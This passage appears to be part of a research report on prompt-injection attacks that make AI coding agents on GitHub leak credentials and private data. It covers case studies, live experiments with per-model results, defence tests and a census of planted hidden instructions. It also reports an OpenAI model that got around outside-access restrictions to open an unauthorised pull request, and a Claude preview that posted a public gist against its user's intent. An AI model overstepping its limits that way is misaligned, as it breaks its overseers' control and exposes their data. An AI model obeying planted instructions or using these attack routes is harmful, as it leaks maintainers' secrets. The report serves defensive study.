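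The researchers mention no response from GitHub or Anthropic. They argue that GitHub could not solve the problem alone, because the connector's code worked as intended and the agent used only the access the user had given it. They recommend limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule their company's product can enforce. They therefore have a commercial interest in the finding, but they published a full record of the session that readers can check it against.

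### Credentials from three companies' agents

Nearly a year later, the same kind of attack worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes how all three agents exposed credentials belonging to the repositories they worked for. The attacker didn't need a separate server, because they wrote the instructions on GitHub and collected the results there too.

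| Agent | What the stranger did | Human step before the leak | What leaked | Where it appeared | Reward for the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Opened a pull request | None | An Anthropic key and a GitHub token | A comment on the pull request, and the workflow log | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Opened an issue and commented on it | None | A Gemini key | A comment on the issue | $1,337 |
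| GitHub's Copilot agent | Opened an issue | Somebody assigned the issue to Copilot | Four credentials, including a GitHub token | A commit in a pull request | $500 |

Anthropic's agent looks for security faults in pull requests, and it posted the stolen credentials as if they were one of its findings. Guan considers the workflow log a stealthier route than the comment, because maintainers rarely read logs. A merge reviewer would probably miss a leak that appears only in a log, since it is not in the pull request's discussion.

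The Anthropic and Google agents started automatically, so the maintainers' last chance to prevent the leak was when they set up the workflow. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows that run on pull requests from forks, and a stranger's pull request normally comes from a fork. The attack on Anthropic's agent therefore threatened only projects that had chosen to give these workflows access to secrets, and Guan notes that such projects exist.

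The Copilot test is the most relevant to merge review because Copilot's pull requests wait for a person to review them. Somebody had to assign the attacker's issue to Copilot, but the page did not display the planted instructions, so that person saw only a harmless request. Copilot then committed a 158-kilobyte file containing the credentials and opened a pull request. A careful reviewer would have wondered what the file was for, but the attacker could download it from the pull request before the review.

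GitHub had given Copilot three protections against this kind of theft: the firewall, the secret scanner, and a measure that kept sensitive values away from the commands the agent ran. The attack got past all three. The scanner's failure is more worrying than the firewall's, because the firewall does not cover leaks through GitHub itself. An attacker who controls the agent can evidently get even credentials in a common format past the scanner.

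All three companies confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Their responses differed:

- Anthropic rated the flaw as critical, blocked one of the commands the agent had used and added security advice to its documentation. It also said that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".
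- Google added warnings to the agent's standing instructions but left its tools unchanged.
- GitHub first closed the report, saying that it knew of the issue and could not reproduce the attack. After Guan sent evidence from Copilot's own code, GitHub reopened the report, called the exposure a known limitation of the architecture and said that it was looking for ways to restrict it.

Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent should still work in principle, but had not attempted a full bypass of the fix.

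The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reported that none of the companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, quotes Guan as saying that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version. Those users had no official notice to update.

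### A private file in a public comment

Noma Security, which also sells security products for agents, published *GitLost*, a demonstration involving GitHub Agentic Workflows, on 6 July 2026. This GitHub feature lets a team describe an automated task in plain language for an agent to carry out. Levi explains in *GitLost* that the tested workflow started when somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and could reply with a comment. It could also read other repositories in the same organization, including private ones.

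Levi's team opened an ordinary-looking issue in a public repository. The agent fetched the README, a project's introductory file, from one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), Noma used its own repositories, not a real organization's. The private README held only a heading and a few words, so this leak was harmless, but the same method would presumably have worked for source code.

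No person approved the comment before it appeared, but it was subject to automated safeguards. One was the filter that Agentic Workflows apply to an agent's writes before posting them. According to Expert Insights, the agent refused the planted request when it came by itself. Levi varied the wording until the agent complied, and the filter did not block the comment. *GitLost*, on the website mcp.directory, examined the published workflow file and adds that the settings limited the agent to one comment but did not restrict its contents.

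An attacker needed a GitHub account to open an issue, and this workflow did not start until somebody assigned the issue. Noma's summary understates these requirements by describing the attacker as unauthenticated and saying that they only had to open an issue and wait. Levi says that a GitHub automation assigned the issue, whereas mcp.directory reports that the researchers did.

A maintainer who assigns issues by hand could have stopped the leak and, unlike the person in the Copilot test, would have seen the request for the private file in plain text. But Levi says the attack also worked with other triggers, and a workflow that starts whenever a stranger opens an issue has no manual assignment step.

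GitHub knew that Noma was going to publish, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). Noma had proposed adding a warning to GitHub's documentation about sharing access keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not added the warning or answered questions from the news site The Register. When mcp.directory published its account, also in July, it had found neither a code fix nor a public statement from GitHub.

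### Whether the workflow was misconfigured

While GitHub stayed silent, other developers argued that GitLost was not a vulnerability in GitHub. The permissions declared in the workflow file allowed only read access to the workflow's own repository. The agent reached the private repository with a separate access token, which the researchers had created with a wider scope. According to mcp.directory, several developers made this objection in comments on the demonstration issue. One of them pointed out that GitHub's documentation already tells users to grant access only to the repositories an agent needs. On the forum Hacker News, another developer compared the setup to running strangers' code in an automated job that holds secrets.

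mcp.directory accepts the point about the token, but replies that a demonstration has to create the condition it is testing. Its authors think the useful question is how many organizations have a similar token in a workflow that strangers can start. They guess that some do, and give no figure. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a technology executive, Vijendra Malhotra, who argues that keeping a repository private protected it only while every reader was a person the company employed. On this view, a token that was reasonable for an employee can be reckless for an agent that takes instructions from strangers.

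The critics are right that the token's broad access caused the leak. With a narrower token, the agent could not have read the private README, however the issue was worded. But people need safeguards partly because they make mistakes elsewhere, including in their settings, and merge review gave no protection against this mistake.

The criticism also applies less well to the Copilot test. There, the agent exposed credentials from its own working environment, and GitHub told Guan that this was a known consequence of the current design. A repository owner who had followed all the advice about narrow tokens might still have lost those credentials. Google's agent likewise leaked a key that it needed to reach the model.

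### The last useful human decision

All of these leaks happened without a merge. In the Invariant and Copilot demonstrations, the private material was in unmerged pull requests. Anthropic's agent posted its comment on the pull request before anyone could decide whether to merge it. The Gemini and GitLost demonstrations involved no pull request, so a reviewer would have had nothing to review.

People could have prevented some of the leaks, but only before the agent wrote anything in public. Invariant's user could have refused a tool call, and whoever assigned the issue to Copilot could have left it unassigned. A person confirming a tool call can see what the agent is about to post if the program shows the details, while a person assigning an issue sees only the request.

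*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a research paper that Guan co-authored, examines attacks in which a maintainer or other authorized person has to start the agent. It describes two ways an outsider can still succeed. The person may overlook instructions that the agent receives, or the text may change between the person's check and the agent's run. Approving the agent's input is therefore a weaker safeguard than approving its output, since the output is what might leak.

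After the leak, a reviewer could still have had Copilot's credentials revoked, but nobody can revoke a salary.

### An attack that merge review would have stopped

In June 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team reported seeing real-world attacks in which people planted instructions in public repositories where agents from several companies read issues and pull requests. In one example, the planted text was invisible on the issue's page but still reached the agent.

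In another example, an agent responded to every new issue on a fork of a large open-source documentation project. It could search and read files and open pull requests. Someone filed what looked like a feature request, and in response the agent opened a pull request that added malicious code to a documentation page. If a maintainer had merged it, the code could have stolen the login sessions of the site's visitors. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to find out which instructions worked before trying them elsewhere.

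This attack took control of the agent, but it could not harm visitors until the change reached the published documentation. A reviewer could have stopped it completely by rejecting the pull request. The GitLost agent had similar powers, but its attacker wanted to read something rather than change the project.

The same report describes a flaw in the Claude Code GitHub Action, a general-purpose Anthropic agent that runs in workflows. Microsoft found that a stranger's text could lead the agent to expose the workflow's Anthropic key and possibly other credentials. Anthropic had hidden credentials from the agent's commands in workflows that outsiders could start, but this protection did not cover all of the agent's tools. When Microsoft tested the attack in its own laboratory with the protection on, the agent revealed the key despite the model's built-in safeguards and GitHub's automatic masking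 of known credential formats. This was the second deliberate attack, after the Copilot test, in which pattern matching missed a real credential.

Depending on the workflow's settings, an attacker could then have collected the key by having the agent post it in an issue comment, print it in the workflow log or send it to an outside address. Anyone can read these settings in a public repository, so the attacker can check in advance which routes are open.

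Microsoft reported the flaw to Anthropic on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic released a fix on 5 May. The fix blocks access to the files that had exposed the key, but strangers' text can still influence the agent, so Microsoft still advises treating workflows that read such text as high-risk when they also hold secrets.

### From single cases to today's agents

A single success, such as GitLost, is enough to show that an agent's comment can carry a private file out of an organization. But the demonstrations are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed, because researchers publish the attempts that work. Levi tried repeated variations before the agent complied, and doesn't report how many failed. Microsoft's team first let a leading model probe the Claude Code action for an hour without its source code, and the model found nothing useful. The researchers succeeded only after they gave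 the model the code and guided its work.

Fendley and colleagues provide the best evidence that the problem extends beyond a few hand-picked set-ups. They built a program that determines whether an outsider's text can reach the agent in a workflow and what the agent can do there, then generates and refines attacks that fit those conditions. It found 4,174 GitHub workflows that an outsider could hijack, for example to leak credentials. These workflows used 15 different ready-made components, including official ones from Anthropic and Google.

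That is far more than the 496 flaws reported in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, though the two studies used different methods and probably counted different things. Both figures count openings for an attack rather than actual thefts, and some hijackable workflows may hold nothing worth stealing.

The agents have also changed since the tests. Invariant used Claude 4 Opus, and Noma's published workflow file names Claude Opus 4.6, although Expert Insights attributes the leak to Copilot. Both are older Claude models now, and Anthropic and Google have altered the products that Guan attacked. Some agents already showed resistance in mid-2026, when *GitInject* (2026) tried and failed to make two agents, one based on Claude and one on Gemini, reveal a GitHub token by asking through an issue. *GitInject* found the leading models more resistant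 to such direct requests in issues than in pull requests.

Better refusals would make these attacks rarer but would not change when a comment becomes public. Invariant's researchers chose Claude 4 Opus because it was a recent model at the time and had extensive safety training, yet a fairly simple attack still worked. A project that relies on its agent to refuse such attacks risks a leak with its current model and settings, and it has to reassess that risk whenever either changes.

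## Live experiments on agents that review and triage

Measuring how often attacks like these fail, and which defences stop them, requires running the same attacks repeatedly on the real platform with different models and settings. *GitInject* (June 2026, since revised) did this for agents that review pull requests and triage issues. In a test that comes close to a direct trial of merge review, the researchers removed the agent's power to merge, and all nine attacks on pull requests still succeeded.

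### Real workflows in disposable repositories

For each run, the researchers' program created a public repository, installed a workflow and then opened the pull request, issue or comment that carried the attack. GitHub ran the workflow as it would for any other project. When the workflow finished, the program recorded the outcome and deleted the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid for every model call, so they put nobody else's secrets at risk.

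The researchers tested five workflows from four providers. Two use Anthropic's Claude, one to review pull requests and one to triage issues. The others use OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Cline, a coding agent that here ran on OpenAI's models. Four are unchanged examples published by the providers. They changed the trigger in the Gemini workflow because GitHub otherwise withholds secrets when a stranger opens a pull request from a fork. Google documents this option with a security warning. Projects that keep the default trigger are not exposed to the Gemini key theft described below.

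In all five workflows, the agent starts without a maintainer's approval. The eleven attacks assume a stranger who can open pull requests and issues and post comments, but cannot change the main branch or read any secrets.

For most attacks, the program determined success from the state of the repository, for example by searching the comments for a stolen credential. An agent under attack could not influence that check. An attack on a review succeeds when the agent fails to mention a fault, which leaves nothing to search for, so a second language model judged those reviews and the researchers checked each verdict themselves.

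Live runs take a minute or two each, which is slower than simulation, but simulations are a poor substitute. The researchers ran 69 combinations of attack, model and task through three existing simulators. Fourteen of the combinations had worked on GitHub. The best simulator, AgentDojo, missed 10 of those 14 and wrongly predicted success for 8 of the other 55. The other two simulators missed all 14. Simulators lack both the credentials that an agent can reach in a real workflow and the restrictions that block some attacks. The essay *We cannot simulate AI security research* likewise argues that simulated environments miss real attacks as easily as they produce false alarms.

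A live test can mislead if it is run from an account that an outside attacker would not have. One attack worked in all five attempts from the repository owner's account. When the researchers repeated it as an outsider, GitHub never started the workflow, so they dropped the attack from their results.

### Results by kind of attack

| Kind of attack | Attempted | Worked with at least one model |
|---|---|---|
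| Leaking a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Listing the owner's private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Manipulating a review | 6 | 5 |
| Wasting the owner's money | 4 | 4 |

The table counts an attack once for each workflow it targeted, and twice where it targeted two credentials. By this count, there were 23 attempts, and 15 succeeded.

The attacks' success depended heavily on where the stranger put the instructions. Some attacks put them in the text of a pull request or issue, and others in an instruction file, which a project's owner uses to tell agents how to work on the project. In the tested pull request workflows, the agent worked on a copy of the project that already included the stranger's changes. If those changes added an instruction file, the agent loaded it as though the owner had written it.

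This is a problem for merge review even as an integrity control, because the stranger's unreviewed contribution had already affected the reviewing agent.

### Results by model

The next table leaves out wasted spending and the Cline workflow. "Text" means the text of a pull request or issue, and "file" means an instruction file.

| Model | Leaks by text | Leak by file | Manipulated review by text | Manipulated review by file |
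|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 3 | No | No | No |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 of 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 1 | No | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 3 | Yes | No | Yes |

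Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, resisted every attack in the table. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini in the experiment, resisted the instructions in the text but followed those in the file. All nine models are now older ones, so the table is better evidence about the two attack routes than about any current agent.

Most models refused a stranger's request in the text of a pull request or issue, and only GPT-4o mini leaked anything that way. But seven of the nine models leaked a credential when the request came in an instruction file, including several that had refused an equivalent request in the text. An agent has good reason to obey an instruction file, since owners use these files to specify how they want the work done. Once the workflow has loaded a stranger's version, the model has no reliable way to tell that the owner didn't write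 it.

The exact wording of the attacks mattered little. The researchers had a language model reword two of them ten times each and tried the results on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version worked when delivered through the file, but none did when delivered through the text.

The researchers also tried the two attacks on Claude agents they had set up themselves on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The file worked in all five runs of each attack on both platforms. The text failed every time on GitLab, as it had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face it leaked the credential in all five runs and manipulated the review in one of five. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent does not separate a stranger's text from the owner's instructions, but they did not confirm this. A model that resists an attack on one platform may therefore not resist it on another.

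### An agent that listed private repositories

One of the successful attacks involved no pull request. In the Cline workflow, anyone can start the agent by mentioning it in a comment on an issue. The agent then reads the issue and posts a reply.

The researchers opened an issue that looked like a routine request. In all five runs, the agent replied with the names of the owner's private repositories, and anyone who could read the issue could see the reply. These names are less sensitive than the repositories' contents, but they can reveal clients, unannounced products or the existence of a security project.

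The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, the weakest model in the study. Claude and Gemini refused the same request in their own workflows, so a stronger model might have prevented this leak. The leak was possible because the workflow let strangers start the agent and the agent's credentials gave it access to private repositories. The researchers recommend letting only the owner and members of the organization start the agent.

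### Nine attacks without the power to merge

The researchers then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. Four leak credentials, four manipulate reviews and one wastes money. The researchers measured usefulness with five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a security fault, spotting missing tests and noticing outdated documentation.

| Defence | Useful tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Leaks that still worked (of 4) |
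|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Agent cannot merge | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Access token not saved among the project's files | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Fewer tools | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Markdown files removed before the agent starts | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent serves only trusted contributors | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Token setting, fewer tools and Markdown removal | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Those three plus trusted contributors only | 3 | 0 | 0 |

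Denying the agent permission to merge stopped none of the attacks, and the agent completed one fewer task. It still posted credentials where the stranger could read them. This result was predictable, because a leak counted as successful once the credential appeared on GitHub, and posting there doesn't require permission to merge. But the test ran on the real platform, where an unexpected restriction could have blocked the leaks, and none did.

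The other five attacks are weaker evidence about merge review than the total of nine suggests. In the manipulated reviews, the pull request contained a subtle fault in a security function, and the agent's review did not report it. Claude did report it in a comparison run without the planted instruction file. The researchers counted the attack as successful once the review left out the fault, whether or not the faulty code reached the main branch. A maintainer who reads the code independently could still find the fault and refuse the merge. This is less likely if the maintainer trusts the agent's review, or if the project counts an agent's approval towards the required approvals.

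Like a leak, wasted spending happens before human review, but it exposes nothing confidential. In the Claude workflow, a very long pull request cost the owner $1.11 in model fees when the agent did the extra work and $0.32 when it refused. A hundred such pull requests would cost the owner a projected $32 to $111, while the attacker would need only a GitHub account.

### Defences that did stop leaks

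The easiest defence in the table is a one-line setting that stops the workflow from saving its access token among the project's files. It blocked three of the four leaks without reducing usefulness. The fourth leak was of the Gemini key, which the setting doesn't protect because the agent's program holds it. The researchers recommend the setting for every repository that uses GitHub's standard step for copying a project into a workflow, whether or not an agent is involved.

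Taking away the agent's ability to run commands blocked all four leaks, but it also prevented the agent from completing one useful task that needed commands. The manipulated reviews were unaffected because they require only that the agent overlook something, which takes no commands. The researchers caution that this defence blocked the methods they tried, and that an agent may still be able to reach a credential another way.

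Instruction files are usually written in Markdown, a simple text format. Removing all Markdown files blocked the three leaks that depended on an instruction file but not the one that used the pull request's text. It also hides legitimate documentation changes from the reviewing agent, and it is likely to become less effective because providers keep adding other file types that can contain instructions.

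Restricting the agent to trusted contributors blocked every attack, but this was certain in advance because every attack in the set came from an outsider. The restriction also prevents an open project from using the agent to review strangers' work quickly, which is the service the defence was supposed to protect. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run involves a similar trade-off.

For a fully automated reviewer that accepts outside contributions, the researchers recommend combining the token setting, fewer tools and Markdown removal. The combination did not prevent one manipulated review or the wasted spending. Fewer tools alone prevented leaks just as well in this test, with the same loss of one task. Using all three still makes sense because one may stop a leak that another misses.

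### How much five runs can show

On GitHub, every combination of attack, workflow and model gave the same result in all five of its runs. Five failures in a row sounds conclusive, but it leaves a lot of room for a lower rate of success. When an attack fails in all of *n* runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that the researchers used (the Wilson interval) is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* = 1.96.

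For five runs this gives 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4%. An attack with a true success rate of 43% would still fail all five runs about 6% of the time. By the same method, five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 56.6%. The researchers would have needed 73 runs without a success to bring the upper limit for a failed attack below 5%.

The true rates are probably closer to 0% or 100% than these limits suggest. In each of the 54 combinations tested on GitHub, the five attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If many attacks had worked a fifth of the time, about two thirds of their groups of five would have contained both successes and failures.

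Very low success rates are harder to rule out, and they matter because a stranger can keep trying and one success is enough for a leak. An attack that works 2% of the time would usually fail every time in five runs. Someone who tried it a hundred times would have about an 87% chance of at least one success, if each attempt were independent and nobody blocked the account.

All nine attacks in the defence test worked when there was no defence. This is a sensible starting point for comparing defences, but not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in general. The test also had only five useful tasks, so a fall from five to four means that one task failed. A larger set might show that removing the power to merge reduces usefulness very little, or rather more.

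### Settings that have changed

The researchers reported the attacks to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before releasing them, so any of these companies may have changed the settings since. Anthropic has changed at least some settings of this kind. According to *CVE-2026-47751* in OSV, a public database of software flaws, a malicious pull request could make Anthropic's GitHub agent expose a workflow's secrets. Anthropic fixed this by having the agent take certain settings from the project's existing branch instead of the pull request. The principle is right, but the listed settings do not include the instruction file used in the experiment.

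Google announced a similar tightening in April 2026. GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) describes changes to how the Gemini agent decides whether to trust a project's folder when it runs without a person present. The changes address a weakness close to the one behind the Gemini results, but they don't protect projects that use an older version. Fixes like this can change a "yes" in the model table to a "no".

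### Attacks that adapt to the agent

The experiment mostly used fixed requests, but a determined attacker would adjust them after each failure. Fendley and colleagues, whose program does adjust its attacks, ran copies of real workflows in private test repositories containing fake secrets. They counted a leak only if a fake secret appeared somewhere an attacker could see, such as a comment, a commit or the workflow's output.

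Their published cases include leaks from agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, triggered by an issue comment. Haiku 4.5 had refused every such request in *GitInject*. The workflows differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a model's refusals in one experiment don't guarantee it will resist a different attack on a different agent.

Other attacks have worked against the largest companies' default settings. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes flaws that had allowed the theft of secrets from Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories. Elad Meged of Novee Security had already disclosed the flaws and gave new details at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single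 issue from an untrusted user could compromise a workflow.

Live experiments cover a small number of set-ups in depth. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* covers many more, but it analyses workflow files without running them, so some of its 496 manually confirmed flaws may be hard to exploit. Of those flaws, 391 involved changes made through GitHub, such as comments, edits and labels, while only 4 involved sending data out over the network. A label can't carry much of a secret, so fewer than 391 would be suitable for a leak. Still, an attacker who controls one of these agents will usually find it easier to publish on GitHub than to contact an outside server. In 429 of the 496 cases, the attacker's text could come from the title or body of an issue, so an outsider would not need to open a pull request.

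## How often leaks and attempts occur on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at agents. They confirmed 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Leaked credentials in commits that people made with an agent's help are far more common than these attacks. Figures in GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) imply about 28,000 such leaks in December 2025 alone.

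### A census of hidden text

An issue can contain text that reaches an agent but doesn't appear on the page, as in the Copilot demonstration. Projects often use such text to guide contributors.

Nakibly, of the security company Radware and the Technion in Israel, and Babo, also of Radware, published their census in November 2026. Two thirds of the items come from their complete collection of public issues and pull requests created from June to September. The rest, including all the comments, come from GH Archive and go back to August 2025.

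They first tried searching one month of text for 3,721 suspicious phrases. This produced 123 candidates, but 116 were false alarms, many of them people discussing prompt injection or testing defences against it. They therefore looked for concealment instead of particular words, and narrowed down the results in stages:

| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| All items searched | 142,716,078 |
| Items with hidden text | 4,902,477 |
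| Flagged by a fast language model as possibly aimed at an agent | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Left after removing text from projects' own templates | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by manual review | 2,281 |

The template check removed 60% of what the stronger model had kept. GitHub copies a project's template into each new issue or pull request, so any hidden guidance in the template looks as if the contributor wrote it.

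Reviewers then inspected every remaining item by hand. The models had labelled 1,019 of these items as attacks, but the reviewers agreed on only 32. They also found 11 attacks that the models had put in a milder category. A second reviewer independently labelled a sample of 243 items, including all 43 attacks.

Most of the 2,281 findings are harmless. In 1,519 of them, projects passed messages to their own agents, for example to stop two agents from taking the same task. Another 374 steered what an agent wrote, such as the language of its reviews, and 345 were limits on what agents could do or requests that they identify themselves.

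Messages between a project's own agents could still become a problem for merge review. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 messages that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment could imitate one, and an agent that didn't check the author might accept it as genuine. Nakibly and Babo saw no attacker copy a real message of this kind.

### What the attackers wanted

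Of the 43 attacks, 19 were attempts to steal secrets, 16 were attempts to make the agent do something else for the attacker, and 8 were attempts to forge the agent's verdict on an issue or pull request. A single account made 11 of the 16 by posting the same bait in its own repositories to gain stars and followers. Excluding those 11, 19 of the remaining 32 attacks (59%) were attempts to steal secrets.

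The attackers used issues in 39 cases and pull requests in only 4. A triage agent reads a new issue straight away, before there is a pull request for anyone to review. The census contains no attacks in comments, but that is weak evidence because GH Archive holds only a small part of recent activity.

These attacks were rare but targeted. Seventeen addressed a project's triage agent, and seven more addressed an agent that reviewed code or ran commands on a server. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. In nine cases the attacker named tools or output fields specific to the project's agent, so they must have studied its workflow first.

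Some of the attackers may have been researchers. Nakibly and Babo excluded clearly labelled, harmless tests but kept six attacks that sent data to services popular with security testers. Keeping them seems right, since those services can receive real secrets and the project can't tell what the recipient intends to do with them.

The attacks show no clear growth. There were 15 in June, including the 11 bait issues, then 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. Over the same months, the number of new public issues and pull requests rose from 18.9 million to 29.4 million.

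Projects rarely remove the planted text. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, some of them in issues that maintainers had closed. Only one of the targeted projects had deleted the item containing the attack. An agent that searches old issues could therefore still find the instructions.

### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo also tested whether the attacks could work on current models. They gave each model the issue or pull request as an agent would receive it, and told it to act as the kind of agent the attacker was targeting. The model's tools were dummies that recorded each requested action without carrying it out.

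Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never followed the planted instructions. The fifth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was the smallest and fastest, and it carried out 8 of the 43 attacks (19%), one of them only partly. These were 4 of the 19 attempts to steal secrets and 4 of the 8 attempts to forge a verdict. Seven of the eight happened when it was acting as a triage agent. Small, fast models are a natural choice for triage because it runs on every new issue.

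Models that resisted sometimes returned no answer at all. Opus did this for 22 of the 43 items, and Sonnet for 16. An agent that does this reveals no secrets but leaves the issue unsorted.

In a second run with the hidden text removed, no model carried out an attack. The scoring almost guaranteed this result, because it counted an action only if the model didn't also take it when the hidden text was missing. Removing hidden text is still a sensible defence against these attacks, but it would also delete the messages that projects send to their own agents. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only text that outsiders have hidden.

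The 19% does not measure how often real attacks succeed. Each model answered only once, so an attack that needed several steps was judged only on its first step. The models' instructions also only approximated those that real projects use, and many projects may run older or weaker models.

### Attacks outside the census

Nakibly and Babo looked for planted instructions, not stolen secrets, so they cannot say whether any of the 43 attacks worked. They also don't say how many of the 19 attempts to steal a secret told the agent to post it on GitHub. Some told the agent to send it to an outside server, which would be a leak but not through a public write.

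The census also leaves out visible instructions. It would have missed Noma's request in the GitLost demonstration, which anyone who opened the issue could see. It would also have missed instructions in a project's files, the more successful route in *GitInject*. The true number of attempts is therefore higher than 43, but nobody knows by how much. Microsoft (2026) gave no count of the attempts it saw.

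Even so, attackers seem to have used few of the available openings. The 43 hidden attacks were spread over 32 repositories, while Fendley and colleagues found 4,174 hijackable workflows. Attackers may have seen nothing worth stealing in the rest, or may not have tried them yet.

### Leaks without an attacker

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the best-documented accidental leak. During an internal evaluation, a model designed to work alone for long periods took part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions call for a pull request on GitHub. The model got around restrictions on outside access and opened one.

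OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but several contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. Six later record submissions cite it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model that another company was testing on the same contest.

This incident is about as close as a real one could come to a test of whether merge review prevents leaks. Outsiders read the pull request and used the idea in it, and closing the pull request could not make the idea private again. The damage was small because the material was a training technique and the people who used it gave credit, but a customer list would have become public in the same way.

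The case also suggests that improving models won't be enough to end accidental leaks. OpenAI's earlier models gave up on the pull request when they met the same restrictions. Because the new model was more persistent, it leaked something that a less capable model would have kept private. OpenAI paused access to the model and added closer monitoring before allowing limited use again.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes another case. An early version of the model was preparing code-related material for a user inside the company and posted it as a public gist, against that user's intent. A gist is a file or snippet that GitHub hosts outside ordinary repositories and without pull requests, so merge review would not have applied to it.

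Two cases are too few to establish a rate. Both became known because AI companies were watching their own models closely and chose to publish what went wrong. A company whose agent leaked a client's name might not notice, and would have little reason to disclose the leak if it did.

People also leak secrets while using or setting up agents. In early 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces of OpenClaw, an AI assistant. One of them gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation. GitGuardian doesn't say whether the assistant or its user made each workspace public. It also found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for connecting models to outside tools, and blames setup guides that tell people to put their keys directly in those files.

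### Secrets in commits made with AI

GitGuardian has the largest set of measurements of accidental leaks. It scanned 1.94 billion public commits from 2025 and found 28.65 million new secrets, 34% more than the year before. It reports a leak rate of 3.2% for commits that credited Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author, compared with 1.5% for all public commits.

In August, commits with Claude Code contained 31 secrets per 1,000, about 2.4 times the rate for commits by people alone. By December the rate had dropped to 13 per 1,000, roughly the same as for people. GitGuardian notes that the drop coincided with the release of a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at the end of September.

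The annual rate of 3.2% is hard to reconcile with these monthly figures, because a yearly average can't be higher than the highest month, which was 31 per 1,000, or 3.1%. GitGuardian may have calculated the two differently, but the mismatch is a reason for some caution about the popular claim that AI doubles the leak rate. Another reason is that commits with Claude Code were about twice as long as others for much of the year, which could account for most of the difference. Even in August, the rate per line of code may have been only slightly higher than for people.

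The number of commits now matters more than the leak rate. Claude Code contributed to 22 public commits in January 2025 and 2.16 million in December. At 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, the December commits would have contained about 28,000 secrets.

That number probably includes some secrets that developers typed in themselves, since a person made each of the co-authored commits and GitGuardian stresses that the developer remained in control. Not all of the secrets would have worked. GitGuardian could confirm that 8.8% of those in the configuration files were live, although many kinds of secret can't be checked. The figures end in December 2025, several generations of models ago.

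GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing secrets and uses the report to advertise them, so it benefits when the problem looks large and AI seems to make it worse. Its finding that Claude Code had caught up with people at avoiding leaks by December goes against that interest, which makes the finding easier to believe.

In the same report, GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Developers are less careful with code they think outsiders can't see. An agent that reads a dozen of a company's private repositories while working on a public one will probably come across a credential.

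### How much agents publish

The 29.4 million new issues and pull requests in September include work by people and agents. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), a market analysis for software buyers and investors, found that 22% of public pull requests in July carried a mark identifying an agent. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* found 21% in a sample up to 31 October. The true share is probably higher, because many tools leave no mark and their work appears under the developer's name.

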